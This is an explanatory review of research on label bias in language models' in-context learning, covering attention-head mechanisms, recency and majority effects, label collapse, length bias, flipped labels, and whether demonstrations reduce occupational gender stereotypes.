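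To test their explanation, Yu and Ananiadou used prompts with two "bar" demonstrations followed by two "foo" demonstrations and deleted the last "foo" demonstration. In the heads they had singled out, total attention fell on "foo" positions and rose on "bar" positions. Recency can't explain this, since the final label was still "foo". But the result almost follows from the softmax, which redistributes the share of any deleted position. The changes in accuracy are more informative. When they deleted a random demonstration of one label or the other from balanced prompts, the two resulting changes in accuracy added up to 9–23 points in Llama-7B, depending on the dataset, and to 3–8 points in GPT-J.

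The simple sum needs a correction for longer prompts, because Gao and Gao found that a reader's total attention to the matching labels barely changes from twelve demonstrations to eighteen. Among prompts of the same length, however, the total grows with the number of matching labels. Both observations would fit a rule in which attention depends on a label's share of the demonstrations rather than its count. If so, adding demonstrations in the same proportions would neither cure majority label bias nor worsen it. But each measured prompt contained every label equally often, and nobody has reported how the readers divide their attention when the labels are unbalanced.

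Feed-forward layers may add to the bias toward the majority label. Gao and Gao describe the last ones in Qwen3-4B as favoring the label seen most often, because these layers counteract changes in the answer. When the query switched class and the margin swung by 1.33 nats, the layers pushed it 0.25 nats in the opposite direction. This is thin evidence for a majority effect, because the prompts held six demonstrations of each label. The layers may counteract changes for another reason.

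### Why the last label counts more

Real reader heads give more weight to later labels, although the formula for a reader's attention weights all matching labels equally, which would make the order of the demonstrations irrelevant. Gao and Gao found that the readers' attention scores rise by 0.5–0.85 nats from the first label to the last, which gives the last label 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. This rise is larger than the 0.2–0.4 nats by which a single reader favours the right class, so a wrong label at the end of the prompt can attract more of the head's attention than a right one at the beginning.

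Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, found a more extreme case in Llama-2 7B. They gave the model one positive and one negative film comment as demonstrations and tested it on 40 others. Head 29 in layer 16 attended mostly to the last demonstration, whatever the query was, and its output favoured that demonstration's label. When they swapped the two demonstrations, the head favoured the label that was now last. Head 19 in the same layer divided its attention almost evenly on average, but usually gave more to the demonstration with the right label for the query. Choosing the label of whichever demonstration this head attended to more would have classified 35 of the 40 comments correctly.

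The contrast shows that attention to the last label and attention to the matching label can occur in separate heads, but not how much of the model's recency bias comes from head 29. Zhou and colleagues selected this head with a test for components that favour a label regardless of the input, so they were bound to find strong examples if any existed.

Yu and Ananiadou proposed that nearby labels receive more attention because the term that gives a transformer information about word order also enters the comparison between the search vector and the keys. When they recomputed attention in their twelve heads without this term, nearby labels lost attention and distant ones gained it, as they had predicted. Some difference between the original and the reversed order remained. They attributed it to earlier layers, where the final position may absorb more information from nearby demonstrations than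 from distant ones. If so, the model's representation of the query is already skewed before it is compared with the labels. Removing the positional term from the twelve heads reduced the variation in accuracy across orders by only 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J, so most of the effect must arise elsewhere.

Position also affects how much harm a bad demonstration does, because an error has more influence in a position that draws more attention than its content warrants. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupted one demonstration at a time and looked for attention heads that attend unusually strongly to that position and whose output changes sharply with the corruption. It calls them "vulnerability heads" and reports that they have a substantial effect on the model's output.

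### Heads that oppose the last label

When Gao and Gao shuffled the twelve demonstrations in their prompts, the average margin stayed the same, although the margins of half the individual prompts moved by more than a nat. The model as a whole therefore did not favour recent labels on average, even if the readers do. Gao and Gao traced this balance to 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 of Qwen3-4B, which they call "brakes" because they write against the most recent label.

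Removing the 24 brakes raised the average margin, which is the right label's lead, by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The model also began to favour whichever label came last, so the larger margin can't be taken as a sign of less bias. As an invented example, suppose that without brakes the margin were +5.0 on prompts whose last label is right and −0.9 on prompts whose last label is wrong. With equal numbers of both, the average would be about 2, three times the original 0.68, but the model would get half of the prompts wrong.

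The rise in the average margin also suggests that the brakes do more than cancel recency. If the last label is right as often as it is wrong, removing brakes that only cancelled recency would raise half of the margins and lower the other half by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. So the brakes must also suppress the label that the readers copy, wherever it appears in the prompt. Gao and Gao compare them to heads that earlier work found to suppress copied words in general.

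Llama-3.2-3B has a similar group of heads, but testing heads individually would not reveal it. Gao and Gao removed 288 heads one at a time, and no single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. Removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats. In SmolLM3, by contrast, three heads account for most of the order effect.

It is unclear how the brakes arise in training. Gao and Gao expected them to strengthen if Qwen was fine-tuned on prompts with many demonstrations, where following the last label hurts predictions. After 400 steps, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 nats in a model fine-tuned on few demonstrations. In both models, the readers had become about three times as important.

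### When every label is the same

The extreme case of majority label bias is a prompt in which all the demonstrations have the same label. Liu tested this with short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", which the model had to label "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat" and the query described a dog, accuracy was 12% or less in all six models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters), compared with 51–86% when the labels were mixed. Liu calls the effect "fixation" and found it in three other tasks, including sentiment.

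The 12% covers only queries whose right answer is the missing label. A model that always predicts "cat" scores 0% on this measure and 50% on a balanced test, so the 12% reflects an almost complete label bias rather than a general loss of ability. Three of the smaller models reached only 51–56% accuracy with mixed labels, which is a weak baseline. The most convincing result is Qwen3-8B's fall from 86% to 0%.

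Whether the models are making a mistake is also debatable. A prompt with eight "cat" labels fits the rule "always answer cat" perfectly, and Liu accepts that a model weighing possible tasks by their probability would take the labels as strong evidence for that rule. The answer is still wrong for a user who wants animals classified. With no demonstrations, the Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B models did the task at 90–100% accuracy, so the demonstrations made them worse at a task they could already do.

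A single exception can break the fixation, depending on its position. One correctly labelled "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. This may partly explain why Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. If the one "dog" label is placed at random, an intermediate average such as 42% could come from some orders that nearly always succeed and others that nearly always fail.

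Label order can also skew predictions in ways that recency bias doesn't explain. When labels strictly alternated between "cat" and "dog" and ended on "dog", Pythia models with a billion parameters or more did 72–81 points worse on dog queries than with shuffled labels. Recency bias would have favoured "dog", but the models apparently continued the pattern, in which "cat" was due next. Suppressive mechanisms found in other models also push predictions away from the last label, but no one has tested whether anything similar is involved here.

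### Encode, then override

To find where fixation arises, Liu used activation patching on the 16-layer model Pythia-1B. Each prompt with eight "cat" labels was paired with a prompt that had the same query but balanced labels. Copying the balanced prompt's attention outputs at the final position in layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431. The balanced prompt gave 0.443. On Liu's item-by-item measure, the patch recovered 98.4% of the gap between the two prompts, with a confidence interval of 84% to 112%. Of all 560 possible sets of three layers, only one did better, and the average set recovered 18%. Patching feed-forward layers had little effect.

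This is good evidence that attention in a few layers carries the label bias. It is weaker evidence of how the model recognises dogs, because the balanced prompt itself gives "dog" a probability of only 0.443. The patch could match that level by roughly balancing the labels, without carrying much information about the animal. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the best five layers recovered 89%. Liu also cites the full recovery from patching all 16 layers, but that would happen in any transformer, because only attention can carry the differences between the two prompts to their final token.

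With the logit lens, Liu saw a pattern described as "encode, then override". When every demonstration given to Llama-3.2-1B had the label "cat", "dog" still scored higher than "cat" on nearly 100% of the dog queries at layers 9 to 11, but on 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it with the demonstrated label.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The score counts only dog queries, so a lens biased towards "dog" for every input at those layers would also give nearly 100%. Comparing the two kinds of prompt doesn't rule this out, since both would show the same distortion. Accuracy also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, so the drop can occur without fixation. Running the same test on cat queries would help show whether the middle layers encode the animal. The patching results don't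 depend on the lens, so they hold either way.

In the experiments on single heads, patching four of Pythia's 128 heads recovered 87.6% of the gap. Setting heads to zero did not reduce fixation and lowered accuracy on balanced prompts. In Liu's terms, the heads are sufficient but not necessary, which matters for any attempt at repair. Patching replaces a push towards "cat" with a signal from a balanced prompt, which can counteract the push from all the other heads. Ablation only removes one push, while the other heads still favour "cat", and other components may compensate for the loss. The comparison is not exact, because Liu describes the ablated heads in one place as the four patched heads and in another as those with the largest direct contribution to "cat", and these lists differ.

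### Do the demonstrated labels limit the possible answers?

The wording of the labels affects which answers receive any substantial probability. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", the models in Liu's tests gave "foo" a probability of more than 92%. When the labels varied among five nonsense words, each word received 8–13%, and "dog" still received less than 0.2%. The varied demonstrations had no single repeated label to copy, so Liu argues that models treat the demonstrated labels as the only possible answers and suppress all others.

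The first half of the claim has more support than the second. In a related test with four animals and no demonstrations, the right answer also received 0.2% or less, because a language model without examples can continue a description in many ways. The nonsense labels may therefore have left the probability of "dog" unchanged. When demonstrations used real words as labels, but only "cat", "bird" and "fish", the probability of "dog" for a dog query was 0.035 in Pythia-1B, 0.345 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.409 in Qwen3-8B. The last two models could often supply the missing animal, but leaving a label out still reduced its probability in all three models.

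When labels have more than one word, label bias can affect one word and leave another unaffected, so measuring only the first word could miss it. With "very positive" and "very negative" as labels, the models began their answer with "very" 74–98% of the time, whichever sentiment the demonstrations favoured. The second word followed the majority. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80–0.86 when all demonstrations were positive and 0.05–0.17 when all were negative. If the label was simply "positive", the models almost never produced "very". Copying the first word of each label would give the same result, so this doesn't prove Liu's claim that the models adopt a template instead of copying words.

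### Why mild imbalance can seem harmless

Reif and Schwartz found imbalance to be much less of a problem. They gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks, with splits ranging from four of each label to all eight of one. Label bias and performance changed little until one label had a single demonstration or none. Both then worsened, in agreement with Liu.

The flat part of their result needn't mean that a mild majority has no effect. For every proportion, they tested one set in which the first label was more frequent and one in which the second was, and they averaged the results by proportion. Suppose that with balanced demonstrations the model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.5 + *b*, and that an imbalance moves this by *s* towards the more frequent label. With two labels, their first measure of bias is simply the distance from 0.5, so the average over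 the two sets is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|b+s| + |b-s|\big) = \max(|b|, |s|).$$

The average doesn't change as long as the shift *s* is smaller than the existing lean *b*. With *b* = 0.08, about the typical value for the base Llama-2 7B, a shift of 0.05 gives distances of 0.13 and 0.03, which still average 0.08. The average starts to rise only when the shift exceeds 0.08. Because *b* differs between tasks, an average over real tasks would curve upward gradually, but a majority label bias that grows steadily could still produce the pattern that Reif and Schwartz found. *BiasICL* tracked predictions in one direction, so the two shifts didn't cancel, and it found the nearly straight line.

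For a deployer, the direction of the skew matters more than the average effect, because a few extra "yes" labels may improve a model that leans towards "no" and harm one that leans towards "yes". The choice of examples also makes a large difference. Reif and Schwartz ran the base Llama-2 7B on each task with five different sets of eight demonstrations. The model's bias, measured as the relative spread in accuracy between labels, averaged 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. Comparing only the extremes of the five sets exaggerates the range, but the sets that produced the most bias also tended to produce the worst performance.

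Prompt format probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Reif and Schwartz included written instructions for each task, which give the model information beyond the demonstrated labels, and found that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to imbalance. Liu mainly tested base models, but two instruction-tuned models still lost 52–87 points when the prompt was plain text. In the chat format it was trained on, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, while for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the effect reversed.

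## How much of a prediction comes from the model's prior?

A prompt with equal numbers of each label can still lead a model to give one answer to everything. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters balanced demonstrations with 20 different pairs of label words. With "strong" and "weak" as the labels, all five models worked normally. With "circle" and "square", they answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 test conditions, whatever the number and order of the demonstrations. Neither label was in a clear majority, so the words themselves must have caused the difference. Three of the models were diffusion models, which fill in masked positions over several steps, but the two ordinary models, which write from left to right, showed the same bias.

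### A lean towards particular words

Word frequency may explain vanilla-label bias, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted topic names more often when they were common words.

Guo and Yuan's results fit that explanation badly. They measured which label each model favoured without demonstrations, first with only the query in the prompt and then with only the word "Answer:". When a model later collapsed onto one label, it was the label the model had favoured with the query alone in 33 of 45 cases, and with "Answer:" alone in 28 of 37. Guessing would get half of them right. In 14 cases one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, and the model favoured the more common word in only seven. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of frequency, but they show that it is a poor way to predict which label a model will favour.

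The prior doesn't determine the outcome either. Before any demonstrations, two separately trained diffusion models gave "positive" similar probabilities, 0.77 for LLaDA and 0.70 for iLLaDA. Given demonstrations, iLLaDA classified film reviews with 87–96% accuracy, while LLaDA stayed close to 50%. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe", iLLaDA initially gave "safe" a probability of 0.61, yet with four or more demonstrations it answered "unsafe" to every query. With four labels, the label that a model collapsed onto was the one it had initially given the highest probability in only 33% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

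Guo and Yuan also used the logit lens to see where the lean arises. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the two label words scored about equally until the last few of 32 layers. In LLaDA, "circle" and "square" already had very different scores before the first layer, where the answer position holds only a placeholder, so neither the query nor the demonstrations can have contributed. But the lens is least reliable this early in a model, and Guo and Yuan did not intervene on any layer to test this interpretation.

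Zhou and colleagues looked for the lean in the feed-forward layers of Llama-2 7B. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where only the weights *m*ᵢ depend on the input. One can therefore apply the logit lens to the vectors *v*ᵢ without giving the model any text. Zhou and colleagues took the vectors that had a label word among their ten highest-scoring words, and added up the scores for each label. "Positive" came out ahead of "negative", and the model also predicted "positive" more often on film reviews without demonstrations. For "good" and "bad", both the difference in scores and the skew in predictions were larger. For "satisfied" and "disappointed", both went the other way.

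This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only three pairs of words. The sum also leaves out the weights *m*ᵢ, so a vector that is hardly ever active counts as much as one that is always active. The sum describes which associations the layers store, but is little help in judging how much each contributes to an answer.

### A lean that comes from the task's vocabulary

Domain-label bias depends on the words of the query. Fei and colleagues measured it as the distance between a model's label probabilities for random English words and for random words from the task's own texts:

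$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \big|\,p(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{task}})\,\big|.$$

When given random words from tweets, GPT-J assigned the label "hate" a probability of 0.95. If it assigned each of the two labels a probability of 0.5 when given random English words, each label's probability differs by 0.45 between the two kinds of input. The bias is half the sum of these differences, ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1.

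Some of those random words came from hateful tweets and may have been slurs, so part of the shift could be a reasonable response to the vocabulary. But the model also labeled most real tweets hateful, although the two classes were nearly equal in size.

Adding demonstrations did not fix this. On three tweet tasks with a large domain-label bias, GPT-J's average macro-F1 (a score that gives every label equal weight) was 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. GPT-3's scores were 51.5, 47.4 and 48.0. GPT-3 also did no better on these tasks as its size increased from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The bias comes from words in the query itself, which demonstrations do not change.

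### Labels of different lengths

A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each extra token multiplies that product by a number below one, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model sorted questions into topics without demonstrations, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

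The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this creates another bias. Suppose "Health" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and "Business & Finance" is three tokens. Once a model has written "Business", the remaining tokens are easy to predict. The scores below use invented probabilities of 0.5 for "&" and 0.98 for "Finance".

| Probability of "Business" | Product for the long label | Geometric mean | "Health" |
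|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the model is more likely to begin with "Business", but "Health" scores higher on the product. In the second, the model is ten times more likely to begin with "Health", but the long label scores higher on the geometric mean. Llama 3.1 over-predicted "Business & Finance" after this normalisation. Much of length bias therefore comes from how the user scores the labels, and changing the scoring rule changes which labels benefit.

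Across eight datasets with five demonstrations each, normalising by length barely changed Llama's average macro-F1 (54.2 before, 54.7 after). Normalising and also correcting for each label's score on empty inputs raised it to 63.5. That gain can't all be attributed to length, because the second step removes any constant bias towards a label. The combined method lowered the score on the two datasets with four or five labels, where five demonstrations are enough to show the model every label in full.

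Label length does not explain the collapses described above. Guo and Yuan tried length-corrected scoring on 15 collapsed cases, and it repaired none of them. Four of their five models also collapsed onto "old" when the labels were "new" and "old", each of which is a single token.

### Do the demonstrated labels matter?

If much of a prediction comes from the model's prior, the labels in the demonstrations might matter very little. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the labels with random ones. They used six models of up to 175 billion parameters, two ways of scoring each, and 16 demonstrations per prompt. Performance usually fell by 0–5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification. It fell more when they used random English words as labels (5–16 points with standard scoring) or took the inputs from unrelated text (3–16 points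 in most set-ups). They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the prompt is laid out.

The experiment shows that a model can perform well without information about which input goes with which label. This is a narrower claim than "labels don't matter", because the model may still use that information when it is available. On a balanced task with two labels, about half of the random labels are right, and the right and wrong ones roughly cancel out, so the demonstrations favor neither the correct pairing nor the opposite one. Some of the models were also close to guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy could not fall much. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, although it still did better than with no demonstrations.

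Flipping all the labels makes the demonstrations contradict the model's prior. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 demonstrations per class and scoring answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, a model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. None of the original GPT-3 models fell further than about 50%, even the one with 175 billion parameters, and smaller models in general changed little. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale and that instruction tuning weakens that ability.

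This design shows which influence is stronger, but accuracy is a crude measure of how much stronger. A score near 50% is especially hard to interpret, because it could come from two strong influences that balance out or from random guessing.

That ambiguity matters for *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which argues that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels at all. With eight flipped demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. The other 52.6% of its answers therefore agreed with the flipped labels, so the demonstrations did change the model's answers. The paper's main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

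His results for tasks with more labels do partly support him. On news articles with four topics, flipped demonstrations disrupted the old classification without establishing the new one. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, yet only 20.8% of the answers matched the flipped labels, fewer than guessing would give.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that both sides had observed a real effect. They distinguish recognising a task, which lets a model apply what it already knows, from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels. With random labels, a model can only recognise the task. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with symbols such as numbers and removed all wording that described the task. Models still tended to associate "0" with negative, so they reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt to remove the effect of this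 prior.

Across 16 datasets, performance with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations were added, while performance with symbols rose. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with symbols as with the correct words. This explains much of the disagreement, because Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, in which learning is weak. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

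The distinction is not sharp. Pan and colleagues accept that a model might succeed with symbols by linking them to a concept it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Gao and Gao's results support this possibility, since their models failed on tasks such as word parity and attached labels only to features they already represented.

### Splitting the margin

Gao and Gao found a way to measure both influences on one scale, which none of these experiments does. They wrote prompts with twelve demonstrations and used the names of the classes as labels, such as "animal" and "food". They then swapped the two words throughout, so that every animal sentence had the label "food". In both versions, the margin is positive if the model gives the answer that matches the demonstrations.

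Let *R* be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and *P* the part that follows the meaning of the words. With natural labels the two agree, and with exchanged labels they conflict:

$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

Half the sum of the two margins is *R*, and half the difference is *P*. Qwen3-4B had margins of 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so

$$R = \frac{5.40 + 0.35}{2} \approx 2.9, \qquad P = \frac{5.40 - 0.35}{2} \approx 2.5.$$

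Across Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama, *R* was about 2.7–2.9 nats and *P* was about 2.2–2.7 nats, so word meaning accounted for a little under half of the margin on these tasks.

These numbers help reconcile the older results. If random labels cancel out, the demonstrations contribute nothing on average and the margin falls from 5.4 to about 2.5 nats. That still favours the right word by about twelve to one, so accuracy would barely change even though the margin roughly halves. If all the labels are flipped, the demonstrations nearly cancel the rest of the margin and the answer is close to a toss-up, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This extrapolates from averages, and individual prompts vary a good deal, but it shows how demonstrated labels can have a large effect that would not be visible in a test with random labels.

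*P* reflects knowledge that a sentence about an otter goes with the word "animal", which normally helps. It does not measure label bias. Suppose a model also leans towards "animal" by *b* nats whatever the query. With natural labels, this raises the margin by *b* when the query is about an animal and lowers it by *b* when the query is about food, so *b* cancels out of the average over equal numbers of both. The split therefore separates the effect of the demonstrations from that of useful prior knowledge, but a fixed lean of the "circle" kind has to be measured separately.

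The two parts are also not fully independent. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the demonstrations gave Qwen a margin of only 1.62 nats on the same sentences, compared with an *R* of 2.9 when the labels were words. Gao and Gao found 110 further heads in Qwen, including readers and brakes, that mattered for word labels but hardly mattered for arbitrary ones. Familiar words are evidently easier to retrieve, so some of what the formula assigns to the demonstrations depends on the labels having a meaning.

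### Where the meaning part comes from

Gao and Gao conclude that *P* lies outside the circuit that retrieves labels from the demonstrations. When they removed all but the last few feed-forward layers, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. Each loss is about 70% of Qwen's margin, which was 5.40 and 1.62 nats respectively, so the experiment shows that these layers matter a great deal but not that they matter more for meaning than for retrieval.

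In more specific experiments on attention heads, they kept 189 heads at the final position in Qwen and replaced the output of all the others with averages. *P* rose by 2.8 nats, which means that the replaced heads had on balance been suppressing the effect of word meaning. The test doesn't show how much the 189 heads themselves contribute to *P*. Some attention must be involved, because the content of the query can reach the final position only through attention. But the step from "this sentence is about an animal" to the word "animal" can happen elsewhere, and the feed-forward layers are a natural place for it because they store associations.

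### How the balance shifts with size

Gao and Gao repeated the calculation for four sizes of Qwen3 base model. The last column is *P* as a share of the natural-label margin.

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | *R* | *P* | Share from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 51% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 48% |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 47% |
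| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 42% |

Larger models have stronger priors, as expected of models that know more about words. But the influence of the demonstrations grows faster, so the exchanged-label margin rises. The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working gate. The ability that Wei and colleagues described as emergent looks here like a gradual change in two quantities, which becomes obvious in accuracy once *R* overtakes *P*. Size alone can't explain this, however, because Qwen3-8B follows exchanged labels on these simple tasks, whereas the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not follow flipped ones on the harder tasks of 2023.

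Attention heads also do more to suppress word meaning as the models grow. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time and added up the effects of those whose removal raised *P*. The total was 1.7 nats in the smallest model, then 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0. They emphasize this total because it rises with the exchanged-label margin at every size. But the combined effect of the readers also rises at every size, and data from four models of one family can't show which of the two explains the margin.

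Instruction tuning increased both *R* and *P* in Qwen3-4B but barely changed their ratio. *R* rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and *P* from 2.52 to 6.75, so *P*/*R* rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Wei and colleagues reported a shift in the same direction, towards word meaning, for PaLM. The tuned model's margin is about 14 nats when the label words fit their classes and only about half a nat when they are swapped.

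## Do demonstrations override the stereotypes a model already holds?

In the larger Qwen3 models, demonstrations can outweigh what the models learned in training about words such as "animal" and "food". Stereotypes also come from training, but under the bias transfer hypothesis, demonstrations would not outweigh them. The hypothesis is that the social biases a model acquires in pre-training reappear after someone adapts it to a task. Earlier studies mostly found no such transfer, but they fine-tuned models that fill in blanks, and many measured bias differently before and after adaptation. *Bias after Prompting* tested the hypothesis for prompting and used the same measure of bias throughout.

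### Measuring a stereotype before and after prompting

The measure uses WinoBias, a pronoun test. Each of its 3,160 sentences names one occupation held mostly by men and one held mostly by women, according to US labour statistics. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face", in which "her" can only refer to the designer. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person.

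For each occupation *o*, selection bias is the difference between two rates:

$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun}).$$

If a model picks the developer in 70% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the developer's score is +40 points. Aggregate bias is the average of these scores over 40 occupations, ignoring their signs.

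The researchers first computed the scores from the model's next-word probabilities, without a task prompt. They then posed a multiple-choice question, either alone or after three demonstrations. In all four models, the scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher.

The size of the bias was less stable. In Llama 3 70B, aggregate bias was 21.96% without a task prompt, 9.88% zero-shot and 11.18% with three demonstrations. The question format more than halved it, and the demonstrations did not reduce it further. Falcon 40B's bias barely changed, at 29.46%, 28.23% and 27.07%. The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, have identical zero-shot results in every column of the paper's main table. This is probably a copying error, so those results can't be used to compare the two models.

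### What a high correlation establishes

A correlation depends on the pattern of the scores, not their size. Suppose three occupations have biases of +60, −40 and +20 points, and prompting halves these to +30, −20 and +10. The correlation between the old and new scores is 1, even though aggregate bias has fallen from 40 to 20 points.

A correlation of 0.90 doesn't even require the occupations to keep their order. WinoBias has 20 male-dominated occupations and 20 female-dominated ones. Imagine that their scores average +30 and −30, and that individual occupations vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10. If prompting kept the two averages but replaced all the individual variation with new random variation of the same size, the expected correlation would be about

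$$\frac{30^2}{30^2 + 10^2} = 0.90.$$

The high correlations are therefore good evidence that most occupations stay biased in the same direction, but not that prompting leaves each bias unchanged. The evidence is weaker still for some other social categories. For example, the paper's correlation of 0.98 for age comes from only two groups, old and not old, with five random seeds each.

The researchers also caution that the correlation does not establish cause. Both measurements use the same sentences, so wording that favours one occupation could affect both. A causal test would have to change the bias in the pre-trained model and check whether the prompted bias also changes.

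### Up to 100 demonstrations against the stereotype

Three demonstrations may be too few to change a model's behaviour, so the researchers gave Llama 3 8B 20 to 100. Stereotypical prompts contained only sentences that fit the stereotype, and anti-stereotypical prompts contained only sentences that went against it. Mixed prompts combined both kinds with ambiguous sentences whose right answer is "Unknown". With no demonstrations, the model's aggregate bias was 27.79%.

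| Demonstrations | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.08% | 24.30% | 26.28% |
| 100 | 30.64% | 20.55% | 18.25% |

With 100 anti-stereotypical demonstrations, the bias was about a quarter lower than with zero-shot prompting. The researchers then resampled the demonstrations so that the occupations on which the model was most biased appeared more often. This lowered the bias to 15.13%, a reduction of nearly half. The correlation with the unprompted scores still stayed at or above 0.90 in all of these tests.

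In sentences where the grammar determines who the pronoun refers to, the resampled demonstrations reversed the model's bias for many occupations, so that it went against the stereotype. In ambiguous sentences, the biases shrank but kept their direction.

Label bias may explain part of the bias that remained. None of the anti-stereotypical demonstrations has the answer "Unknown", and Liu's experiments suggest that models tend to avoid answers that the demonstrations leave out. The mixed prompts do include "Unknown", and with 100 demonstrations they reduced bias more than the anti-stereotypical prompts did before resampling. They also lowered accuracy on unambiguous sentences from 94.93% to 83.12%, perhaps because the model answered "Unknown" too often.

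Copying can't fully explain the reduction. With 100 anti-stereotypical demonstrations, aggregate bias was 16.77% when their occupations did not appear in the test, lower than the 20.55% when they did. The model must have learned something more general than which pronoun goes with which job.

### Prompts that address the stereotype directly

*Bias after Prompting* also tested prompts designed to reduce bias. These are the zero-shot results for Llama 3 8B:

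| Prompt | Aggregate bias | Correlation with unprompted bias |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.79% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.83% | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing through explanation | 29.03% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders, then the original terms | 5.67% | 0.69 |
| Statement that *all* workers defy the stereotype | 18.05% | −0.62 |
| Statement that *most* workers defy the stereotype | 9.33% | −0.47 |

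Instructions and self-debiasing made little difference. The most effective method asked the question with neutral placeholders, then repeated it with the original terms. It lowered bias from 9.88% to 5.98% in Llama 3 70B and from 28.23% to 17.98% in Falcon 40B. The researchers count both cases as failures to break bias transfer because the correlations remained at 0.88 and 0.93. For people affected by the models' answers, a reduction of more than a third matters more than the correlation. However, the method also reduced Falcon's accuracy from 92.82% to 77.05%.

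The last two prompts in the table state the reverse of a stereotype, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" left the bias near 29%, so the content of the assertion matters. In Llama 3 70B, however, the "all" version raised aggregate bias from 9.88% to 28.96%. The model got 99.49% of the anti-stereotypical sentences right but only 83.31% of the stereotypical ones. The correlation was −0.80, which means the prompt had replaced the stereotype with its opposite.

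### Evidence from 2026

Some newer results seem to contradict bias transfer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames. When the models estimated a person's status from a surname alone, seven of the eight gave significantly more weight to high status for elite surnames than for common ones. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities. The applicants' profiles were identical except for the name, and elite surnames brought little or no advantage. Across the eight models, the strength of the association between surname and status correlated at only 0.20 with the surname's effect on decisions.

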